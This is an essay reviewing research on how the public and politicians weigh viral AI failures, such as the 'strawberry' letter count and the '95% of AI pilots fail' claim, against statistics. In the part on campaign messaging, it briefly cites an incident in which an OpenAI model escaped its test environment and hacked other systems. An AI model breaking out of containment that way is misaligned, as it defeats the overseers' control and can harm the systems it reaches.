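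Other research suggests that people do form a general opinion of an AI system. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Without feedback, people expected the AI to get three more of 12 questions right than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic. After many rounds of feedback, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

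This is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' findings if people start with a strong general opinion of AI that one ordinary answer barely changes. The effect of an extraordinary answer is less clear, because neither study selected answers for being striking.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. The assistant had a fixed accuracy for each task. Within a task, participants revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would require. Their estimates also partly carried over to the next task. A participant whose final estimate for one task was 10 points higher than another's started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

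Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would judge the system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one kind of language task is often good at others, and carrying over a third of one's opinion from one task to the next may be reasonable for someone new to the technology. Doing so becomes a problem when the first task was a poor sample of what the system does.

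People may learn less from an AI system's results than from a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people saw identical sequences of right and wrong predictions, which the researchers attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. People responded most strongly to a good record when they thought it was a human's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people, but predict other people considerably better.

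In these experiments, people often reacted too little to a fair sample of AI's results, so the common complaint that they overreact to its mistakes is too simple. But viral posts aren't a fair sample, and even someone who updates too little by the standards of Biswas and colleagues can infer far too much from one. In the earlier comparison of two models, a failure posted by one of 50,000 users should have moved a reader only from 50% to 50.2%. A reader who mistakes it for a random attempt, and then goes only half as far as Bayes' rule would require, still ends up at about 70%.

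### A test that found no clear effect of easy errors

The best evidence against human projection comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Each participant saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

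Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it best for people to bid what the chance was worth to them. More errors led to lower bids, as expected, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen them on hard ones bid 25. After rounding and statistical adjustment, the gap was about one cent and wasn't significant (p = 0.16). It didn't grow when people saw more errors.

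This conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems to. In their mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered people's estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. The margin of error in the diagram experiment reaches roughly 3 cents, so its result is compatible with either a 2.5-cent effect or no effect. A 3-cent effect would also be about as large as the effect of two more errors in ten. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and bids also depend on how well people think they can write instructions for the tool.

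The difference may also come from how much participants knew about the AI's performance. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results and then a summary with the percentage of errors, while Dreyfuss and Raux's saw one result. Somebody who knows that a tool fails three times in ten has less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistake it made.

The pattern was also easy to learn, because the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones, or the reverse, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI system whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's, as long as they can tell what those are. For example, people trust a calculator even though it can't hold a conversation. Participants who had spotted the pattern could also have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex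 ones, which would leave their average bid unchanged.

Beliefs and bids may not change together, either. When the researchers asked people before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, easy errors hurt those expectations more than hard ones did (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who followed AI news didn't react this way. This comparison of bids was exploratory and one of dozens, but it remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. If the result holds up, projection may fade as people get used to AI's odd mistakes, and it may have been stronger in 2023 than it is now.

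A screenshot on social media resembles the mathematics experiment more than the diagram experiment, because it shows one result and no error rate. The findings of Anthis and colleagues do not show that absurd failures do no special harm to people's judgement. But anyone who cites human projection should acknowledge that research has also looked for it and failed to find it.

### What people remember the next day

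Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. But someone may form an opinion about an AI law days after seeing a screenshot, so it matters what they remember. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared how long stories and statistics affect people's beliefs.

Participants read about three imaginary products and guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. For one product, they saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story about one review. In one such story, a rude waiter served stale fish to a man called Justin, who vowed never to return. For the third product, they got no further information. They guessed again a day later, with money at stake both times.

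At first the statistics changed beliefs more than the stories did, but after a day the statistics' effect had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories. At these rates, a story that starts with about 40% of a statistic's effect would match it a day later (0.27 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.4).

The difference came mainly from forgetting. In the 2022 working paper, Graeber and colleagues report that people failed to recall what they had learned in 73% of cases after a statistic and in 39% after a story. When people remembered correctly, the effects of the two kinds of information lasted about equally well. The researchers attribute the difference in recall to interference, since people easily confuse one set of percentages with another, while a story about a particular person is harder to mix up. The gap widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and stories had a less lasting effect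 when they resembled one another.

People who want to know whether AI Overviews are reliable can easily remember the suggestion to put glue on pizza, but would probably forget an accuracy figure by the next day. A reader who has seen fifty similar screenshots, however, may remember few of them individually. These are extrapolations from research on restaurant reviews that tested memory after one day, and the same percentages may not apply to AI. Repetition also works differently outside the laboratory, where each new article about AI can remind readers of a famous failure.

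Beliefs based on false stories may be especially hard to change. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in the beliefs they formed after false stories than after false numbers, although those beliefs were further from what a rational reader would have concluded. The effect seems to have occurred even in people who said the story hadn't influenced them. If the same is true of forged AI answers, people's own reports are a poor measure of whether a fake has affected them.

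*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared how persuasive anecdotes and statistics are. Statistics were more persuasive when people had little emotional stake. When emotions ran high, as they do when the subject is a severe threat, people's health or the reader's own situation, anecdotes persuaded more.

By that account, a table of error rates should persuade people at least as well as an AI answer about eating rocks, which is funny and threatens nobody. It should be much less persuasive than an example of a chatbot explaining how to attack a crowd or giving a cancer patient bad advice. Examples about danger would then persuade people most.

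### An experiment on real viral posts

None of these experiments used real viral posts about AI. Researchers chose mathematics problems, diagrams or restaurant reviews because they could control them. A viral post differs from these materials in several ways at once. It is unusually funny or frightening, it comes with thousands of likes and comments, and someone picked it from an unknown number of attempts.

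A better experiment would first collect posts by a fixed rule, such as every post about an AI output that passed 10,000 shares in a given month, including both successes and failures. It would need several dozen posts, because a result based on one screenshot might reflect something peculiar to it. Within days, before the companies changed their products, the researchers would run each post's prompt a few hundred times on the same model. They would also run related prompts, some easier for people and some harder, and unrelated ones. These runs would give the true success rates that viewers ought to predict.

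Participants would then be randomly assigned to see one of five things: the post, the post with its success rate, the success rate alone, a typical output from the same model, or nothing. They would bet on how the model would do on the original prompt, the related prompts and the unrelated ones, first immediately, then a day later and a month later. The study would need around 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, assuming that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points. That difference is about the size of the easy-failure effect in the mathematics experiment. Politicians would need a separate study, since they may weigh stories and data differently from the public.

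Most existing studies don't report whether seeing a single striking example makes people's predictions about AI more accurate, which is the important measure. A post could change people's minds a lot and still leave them better informed, particularly if they had been relying on an old impression of AI. If people who saw the posts predicted worse than people who saw nothing, the case for distrusting single examples would be much stronger. If they predicted better on the original prompt but worse on everything else, the remedy would be to tell viewers how far each example generalises.

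## How politicians weigh stories against data

Politicians might handle a striking example better than the public, because they have staff, read reports regularly and know that people are trying to persuade them. They might also do worse, since many have firm opinions to defend and little time. Researchers have tested this in experiments with real officials, but nearly all the experiments concern subjects such as hospitals, schools and rent rather than AI.

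### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

One exception is a field experiment from late 2021. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December and linked to further information.

The researchers randomly varied the emails in two ways. Some contained a narrative, some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics and social impact. Each of the six versions went to roughly 1,200 offices. One narrative described growing competition between the United States and China. Another told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial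 recognition error.

The researchers then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. According to their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, narratives raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the control emails. They conclude that the two worked equally well, and that the economic and ethical versions worked as well as each other. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did legislators in states with less experience of AI policy.

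These are relative increases. If 5% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%. More importantly, a click shows interest rather than belief. A legislator who opened the story about Williams might have concluded that facial recognition rarely works, that the police used it carelessly, or nothing, and in some offices an aide probably clicked instead. The narratives also weren't all anecdotes, since the story of rivalry with China is a broad account of world politics rather than a single case. The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet can, but it doesn't show which leaves the legislator better informed.

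A similar experiment in Denmark found a small advantage for data. For *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg (2024) emailed more than 6,000 candidates in the weeks before the local elections of November 2021. Each email offered a report on climate change or public schools and highlighted one type of information in it, chosen at random from statistics, public opinion, media coverage and the positions of rival parties. Candidates were most likely to open the report when the email promised statistics (26.9%) or public opinion (26.5%), although the researchers had expected rival parties' positions to attract the most interest. The rate for media coverage was 3.7 percentage points lower than for statistics (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.7).

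In 18 interviews, candidates and elected politicians said they often hear about a problem from citizens and then turn to statistics to understand it. People tend to describe their own habits flatteringly, but the click data support these accounts. Media coverage of schools differs from one pupil's story, and many of the candidates had never held office, but neither experiment supports the common belief that politicians avoid numbers.

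### When a story contradicts a statistic

A politician who opens a report full of statistics may still give a story at least as much weight. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, tested this with about 300 elected officials in Chile, mostly from local government. They all read about Jorge, a patient who had just received care at the local public hospital. In one version, Jorge complained that the staff had treated him badly and vowed never to return, but the hospital reported that only about 1% of users complained. In the other, Jorge was delighted, but about 20% of users complained.

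The first hospital had the better numbers, but officials gave it an average rating of 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.8 for the second.

Cruz concludes that politicians "consistently ignore statistical information". The experiment can't show that, because the story and the statistic always changed together. Suppose that switching from the bad story to the good one adds S points to the rating, and switching from 20% complaints to 1% adds T points. The experiment measured only the difference:

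S − T = 2.5

The officials may have ignored the statistic (story effect S = 2.5, statistic effect T = 0), or given it some weight but less than the story (S = 4.5, T = 2). Cruz acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects, because doing so would have required more groups than a sample of 300 allowed.

Officials also had some sensible reasons to discount the number. It came from the hospital, and many unhappy patients never complain. Officials also had nothing to compare it with. Chilean surveys put dissatisfaction with municipal health services at about 17%, so 20% is fairly ordinary and 1% is remarkable. Someone who didn't know this might have found neither figure very informative. Still, caution alone doesn't easily explain why the hospital with twenty times as many complaints came out 2.5 points ahead.

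Politicians were no better than the public at weighing a statistic against a story. When Cruz gave the same texts to 1,325 Chilean citizens, they rated the hospital with the bad story and the good statistic at 4.8, slightly higher than the politicians did. Citizens with higher education rated it at 5.0.

In another part of the survey, officials read either about one man's bad experience with the tax service or about the percentage of users who complained. After some unrelated questions, they wrote down what they remembered. Those who had read the story scored 0.79 out of 2 for accuracy, compared with 0.59 for those who had read the percentage. Graeber and colleagues found a larger memory gap in the same direction over a day. In a third test, officials were no more likely to choose a newspaper article when its headline focused on individual people. About 80% chose the article about drought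 over the one about wildfires either way.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a US experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, in which 232 elected local officials each read about two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. Some read strong evidence from multiple studies with large samples, while others read weak evidence from one small study or anecdotal reports. For cash assistance, the strong version summarised scholarly reviews and the weak one cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

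The two experiments put officials in different situations, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Cruz. The Chileans had to weigh a story against a statistic that pointed the other way. The Americans read either strong or weak evidence on each policy, with nothing to contradict it, and a news item about a small programme is probably less moving than a story about a mistreated patient. The strong and weak texts also came from real sources that may have differed in more than rigour, so better methods may not explain the whole difference. Both results would make sense if officials use good data when it is all they have but let a vivid case override it when the two conflict, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

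### Large effects and weak methods

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors from six Western democracies. The politicians treated evidence as less informative if it came from a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), gave an imprecise estimate or showed only a correlation, but most of them still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, they found good and bad evidence equally persuasive. More professionalised politicians were no better at telling good evidence from bad.

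*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a study from Harvard's People Lab, found much the same among people who work in local government. In November 2025, the researchers asked 1,713 US local officials and staff to compare pairs of imaginary programmes, with up to 15 facts about each in a table, and say which they would recommend. They randomly varied the facts to estimate how much each one mattered.

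| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

A large effect influenced respondents just as much when the evidence came from focus groups as when it came from a randomised experiment. They also rated a study with a large effect as more trustworthy than an otherwise identical study with no effect, by about a third of a standard deviation. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

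Only 2.5% of the respondents held elected office, and fewer than 1% of the people emailed took part, so the exact numbers may not apply to legislators. Respondents might also have skimmed past the method because each table had so many facts, though pilot studies gave similar results with fewer than ten facts per table and with more than twenty.

The way researchers express an effect matters too. Respondents were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table showed that effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. If a company's AI agent improves from completing 2% of tasks to 4%, the company can truthfully report either a 2 percentage point increase or a 100% increase.

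Another set of experiments measured how far people's beliefs depart from what the evidence supports. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited policymakers, aid workers and researchers, mainly at workshops run by two development banks. Participants first spread their probabilities over a range of possible effects of an aid programme. They then saw the results of studies and did it again. The researchers compared their revised beliefs with this standard rule:

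new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

Here V₀ is the variance of the person's belief before they see the new result, and V₁ is the variance of that result. A less precise result has a larger V₁ and should change the person's mind less.

Suppose a legislator thinks an AI agent can complete 20% of a set of office tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a test then puts the figure at 60%. If the test has a standard error of 10 points, k, the weight on the test result, is 0.8 and the legislator's estimate should rise to 52%. If the standard error is 40 points, k is only 0.2 and the estimate should rise to 28%. Someone who doesn't distinguish between the two tests might use a k of 0.5 for both and end up at 40% either way, which is 12 points too low after the more precise test and 12 points too high after the other.

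Vivalt and Coville found this kind of neglect, and also found that people responded more to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. Together, the two biases could make people expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule would imply and feel too certain of it. Policymakers and researchers didn't differ significantly in how biased they were, so expertise may not protect against these mistakes. People came closer to the rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

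It is unclear what counts as "better than expected" for AI. An agent's success at hacking a simulated network is good news for its developer's investors but bad news for a legislator who worries about cyberattacks. If people respond more strongly to what they hope is true, the same result would change these two audiences' beliefs by different amounts.

### Evidence that conflicts with existing opinions

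Politicians can also misread clear data if they don't like the answer. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of all those in the country. They first asked the councillors for their views on private companies providing public services. Later, they showed them invented figures for two suppliers and asked which performed better, a question with only one correct answer.

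Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled only A and B, while others saw them labelled as public and private. Comparing the two groups made it possible to tell political bias from trouble with arithmetic. Councillors who saw the public and private labels tended to misinterpret figures that conflicted with their opinions.

Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would reduce this bias, because people would find it harder to explain away. In another experiment, they gave some councillors more figures, all supporting the same correct answer, but the bias grew. A similar survey of 1,006 Danish citizens produced much the same pattern.

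This suggests that evaluators may not convince a sceptical legislator by writing a longer report. How far it applies to AI depends on how strong legislators' opinions about AI are. Danish councillors argue about privatisation all the time, whereas *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), which surveyed 129 state legislators, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan and raises the question of whether that will last. If AI becomes a party issue, legislators may start to read evaluations the way the councillors read figures labelled "public" and "private". Legislators can also have strong motives unrelated to party, such as a large data centre in their district.

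### Why a persuader might choose an anecdote

People who want to persuade officials may choose to present an anecdote even to a perfectly rational audience. *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In an earlier version of the paper, *Statistics Speak, but Anecdotes Stick*, a policymaker wants just enough votes to pass a policy in a referendum. Before seeing the results, the policymaker must commit to revealing either the policy's exact average effect on all citizens or its effect on one citizen.

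The citizens are sceptical of the policy, but they can learn from one another's experience because the policy affects people with similar backgrounds in similar ways. The "umbrella effect" favours using a statistic, since everyone responds more strongly to it than to an anecdote. The "wild-card effect" favours using an anecdote, because sceptical citizens need a very good result to change their minds, and one person's outcome varies more than an average and is therefore more likely to be spectacularly good.

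A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose there are four equally large groups of citizens, and the policy's effect on each citizen follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, then, everyone expects to lose a little. Effects have a correlation of 0.8 within a group and none between groups. Citizens vote yes if the evidence makes them expect a gain. The chance of this is

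Φ(−0.5 / (b × s))

where b is how strongly a citizen responds to the evidence, s is the standard deviation of the evidence and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The umbrella effect works through b and the wild-card effect through s.

| Evidence | b | s | Chance of winning at least one group | Chance of winning all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all citizens | 1 for everyone | 0.45 | 13% | 13% |
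| One citizen's outcome | 0.8 in that citizen's group, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 27% | 0% |
| Average of one group | 1 in that group, 0 elsewhere | 0.89 | 29% | 0% |

An advocate who needs only a quarter of the votes can double the chance of success by choosing the anecdote, but one who needs a majority should choose the statistic. In the first case, the average of a single group works slightly better than either. Bardhi and Bobkova call this average a "local statistic" and find that it is the best choice when the advocate can decide how many people to include. The group should include more people than the advocate needs to persuade, but when only a few votes are needed, it is so small that the average is almost an anecdote.

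A committee vote on an AI bill may depend on two or three undecided members. If they all represent rural districts, a lobbyist might persuade them more easily with the story of how an AI system affected one rural hospital than with a national average. It would be reasonable for the members to respond to the story, because that hospital resembles the ones in their own districts.

Real lobbyists can look at many cases before choosing one, an advantage that the model rules out. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models this situation with a sender who sees several true anecdotes and passes one on to a receiver with somewhat different preferences. Even if the difference is small, the sender tends to choose extreme anecdotes. A receiver who knows which way the sender leans can correct for this and won't be wrong on average, but learns less than they would from a typical case. As a result, a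 receiver may learn more from a like-minded sender with few anecdotes than from an opposed one with many.

Legislators can correct for a sender's motives only if they know what those motives are. They can guess why a company is showing off its own product, but the motives of an unfamiliar non-profit are harder to guess, and those of whoever first posted a screenshot are harder still.

Campaigners on AI risk test which cases persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held that summer with conservative and liberal voters. The firm recommends a story that begins with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, continues with the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. The incident was real, but Engagious recommends it because it is part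 of a story that persuades voters, which is not evidence of how often AI agents behave this way.

### What carries over to AI

A large effect can make officials overlook a weak method, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. It appeared among elected politicians in six countries and among US local officials and staff. An AI demonstration usually shows a dramatic result from very few attempts, often with no comparison to web search, as was apparently the case at the NCITE sessions. Officials will therefore probably give demonstrations more weight than they deserve.

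Cruz's result is harder to apply to AI. Most officials have been to a hospital and have some idea of what a good one is like, but few know whether 60% on a benchmark is impressive. That might make them rely even more on stories about AI, or it might make them more willing to listen to experts, since they have less experience of their own to set against the data. Schiff and Schiff's experiment doesn't settle the question, because legislators from states with less experience of AI policy were more likely to engage with both narratives and expert information.

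These experiments also did not test live demonstrations. Jorge's story was a few lines of text, while someone at a demonstration can type a question, see the reply and ask another. This could make a demonstration more persuasive than a story and also more informative, because someone who tries ten questions may see the system fail at three.

Most participants in the survey experiments were local officials who answered alone within minutes. Members of Congress have committee staff, hearings and often months to hear from the other side. Cruz warns that such experiments may overestimate how much a story matters in practice. They could also underestimate it if legislators forget the statistics during those months but remember the story.

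### The missing trial

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they showed officials the same AI capability in different forms and then checked what the officials believed. Such an experiment would be feasible, because political scientists have already run randomised trials inside legislatures. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators on real bills while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. In the *Limits of Lobbying* experiments, real lobbyists delivered the information in two legislatures, one with few resources and one with year-round sessions and high salaries.

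A trial on AI would divide officials into four groups. One would see a demonstration of a capability, one would get a summary of a systematic evaluation of it, one would get both, and one would get neither until the trial was over. The last group is needed to measure how much each kind of information changes officials' views. Cruz's experiment had no such group, so it couldn't show how much either kind changed participants' views. The same presenter should deliver every briefing in person and take the same amount of time, so that differences in delivery don't affect the results.

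The researchers would need several capabilities that other people had already measured well. A demonstration should give a roughly correct impression of some, such as software that copies a politician's voice, and a misleading impression of others. The misleading demonstrations could include planning a chemical attack, where a model's expert-level text did little to improve people's plans, and an office task that an agent completes only one time in five. In the chemical attack demonstration, the presenter could blur the dangerous details. Presenters should rehearse and choose the prompts that work best, as they normally do for demonstrations to officials. The summary should state the number of attempts, because Vivalt and Coville found that people use this number better than a confidence interval.

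Officials would answer questions with known answers before the briefing, immediately afterwards and six weeks later:

- Out of 100 attempts under the stated conditions, how many would succeed?
- How much better do beginners do with this system than with web search?
- How well would the same system do at a related task that the briefing didn't cover?

The officials would spread their probabilities over a range of answers, as the workshop participants did, so that the researchers could measure certainty as well as accuracy. The survey would also ask whether they support particular proposals, such as requiring developers to report uplift. But support for a proposal can't be scored as right or wrong, and a demonstration might raise support by informing officials or only by frightening them. The main outcome should therefore be how accurate their beliefs are after six weeks.

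If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the trial would need about 140 officials in each condition, or 560 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions. To allow for 30% of participants skipping the last survey, it would need to recruit 800, about one in nine US state legislators. Recruiting that many would be hard, since only slightly more than one in ten of the officials Cruz contacted completed a survey.

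Zelizer's approach would need far fewer people. Each official could learn about four capabilities, one in each condition, with the pairings assigned at random. If the same person's estimates for different capabilities have a correlation of 0.3, about 100 officials would be enough. But a dramatic demonstration at the start could affect an official's later estimates. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomising the order and leaving a week or more between briefings.

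The officials who got both the demonstration and the summary would be the most interesting group. If their beliefs were still as accurate after six weeks as those of officials who got only the summary, demonstrators could continue their demonstrations and add a page of results. If their beliefs were accurate on the first day but had drifted towards those of the demonstration-only group by the sixth week, someone would have to remind officials of the figures shortly before they voted.

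## What viral claims of AI failure changed

Until someone runs such a trial, researchers can only study the effect of viral examples by following individual cases. Two claims of AI failure spread especially widely. One, which began as an anecdote, is that chatbots can't count the letters in "strawberry". The other is that 95% of companies' AI pilots (limited trials before wider use) fail. That figure looked like a statistic, but it probably depended on two or three companies.

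### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, many people asked chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry" and were told two. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) calls the question one of the "now-classic" ways to show how the technology fails. Unlike most viral failures, this one was easy to reproduce, so researchers could study it properly.

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number, so the model doesn't receive letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's correctly, the model must have learned that these pieces contain zero, one and two r's, and must then add those numbers. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of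 Tokenization* (2024) points out that a model that is wrong about one piece will get the wrong total even if it adds correctly.

Tokens may not be the whole explanation. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) reports that splitting words into single letters before the models received them didn't help. Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 randomly chosen words. The models usually recognised which letters a word contained but often miscounted those that appeared more than once. GPT-4o's errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.50) than with the number of tokens (0.19). Most of the models couldn't handle letters that appeared more than twice, such as the r in "strawberry".

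More recent evidence again points to tokens as the cause. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Of the 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random strings should have been harder. Random strings break into shorter tokens, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so each token hides less of the spelling.

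Both explanations are probably partly right. A model may fail to identify the letters in a token reliably and also count poorly. This would explain why GPT-4 answered correctly when users first asked it to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list, as the *Primer* reports.

The viral "strawberry" example fairly represented how well the models of 2024 counted letters. Even GPT-4o, the best model Fu and colleagues tested, miscounted at least one letter in 17% of the words, and most models did so in more than half, although the prompt included the correct counts for "strawberry" as an example. People were right to conclude that they shouldn't trust a chatbot to count letters. The evidence gave much weaker support to the conclusion that a system that can't count letters can't do anything difficult, which is a typical case of human projection.

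A model's accuracy at counting letters can be a poor guide to its other abilities. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, but gave one model in each pair extra information about how its tokens are spelled. In the largest pair, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, while scores on most English-language benchmarks changed by less than two points. Asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two and the altered one answered three. Anyone who used that question as an intelligence test would have overestimated the difference between the two models.

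Letter counting is somewhat related to general ability. Larni and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on counting the characters in a string, and accuracy rose from 70% to 88% to 96% as the models got larger. A failure is therefore some evidence that a model is weak, but there are much better ways to assess a model's ability.

### How newer models do

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, already answered the letter-counting question correctly in 2024, although it took about 22 seconds. Models' wider difficulty with the letters in words lasted longer. *CharBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o averaged 71% across four such tasks. Counting a letter was the easiest of the four for the models tested, but it was still "far from solved".

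According to Rabe and colleagues, many models had improved on the original question by January 2026, but recent ones still made mistakes on small variations of it. Their evidence for these mistakes is a handful of examples rather than a success rate, so it has the same weakness as the original screenshots. Developers also have an obvious reason to fix their models' answers to a famous question, and the correct answer is now widely available online. A model that gets "strawberry" right may therefore have learned to count letters or only memorized that answer.

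Small models can still be very bad at this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several models anyone can download did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. Versions of Gemma and Qwen mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

Larni and colleagues' October 2026 tests of eight downloadable models give a more mixed picture. The larger models scored at least 90% in most of their results on four short tasks, such as counting characters and recognising palindromes. But the best model succeeded only 6.75% of the time at copying out the text between two character positions in a long document.

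None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models miscount letters. The studies also tested models without tools, but an agent that can run code could count the letters with a one-line program, and a user who needs an exact count can ask it to do that.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The second claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Most people heard it through a Fortune article that August, whose headline said that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review, among others, repeated it, according to a 2026 video by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Readers couldn't easily check the claim, because the link to the report led to a form that asked for their personal details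 and why they wanted it.

The report's own figures don't support the headline. MIT NANDA found that 60% of organisations had looked into custom AI tools or tools sold for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the success rate was therefore

5% ÷ 20% = 25%

The other 80% of organisations had no pilot that could fail. Wiblin compares the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages, when most have never been on a date. MIT NANDA made the same mistake as journalists when it referred to a 95% "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

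The 5% was attached to several different claims, both in the report and in the press:

| Source | 5% of what? | What did the 5% achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA, figures for each stage | All organisations | A custom tool in production |
| MIT NANDA, summary | AI pilots | Millions of dollars in value |
| Fortune | AI pilots | Rapid growth in revenue |
| Virtualization Review | All organisations | Any business return |

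Fortune's wording comes from the opening of its article, which beSpacific's *MIT report* reprints. The last row comes from Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). The four claims describe different outcomes, so they are very unlikely to all be true. For example, a company can put a tool into production and save some money without earning millions from it.

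MIT NANDA counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin adds that the effect had to appear within six months, and considers this very strict, because a project that broke even or was on course to make money the following year would count as a failure. But the standard was also loose in another way. MIT NANDA acknowledges that the figures come from individual interviews and not from official company reporting, so a failed tool could have been counted as a success if an executive was enthusiastic about it.

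### Three companies out of 52

Fortune described research with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found that the paper itself gives 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and thinks that the 5% comes from the interviews alone. If so, it represents two or three organisations. (Neither number gives exactly 5%, since two out of 52 is 4% and three is 6%. The published figures may be rounded, or some may have a different base, as MIT NANDA notes that sample sizes vary by category.)

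The Wilson score interval shows how uncertain such a small count is. For a share p in a sample of n, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. With three successes in 52 organisations, it runs from about 2% to 16%. With two, it runs from 1% to 13%.

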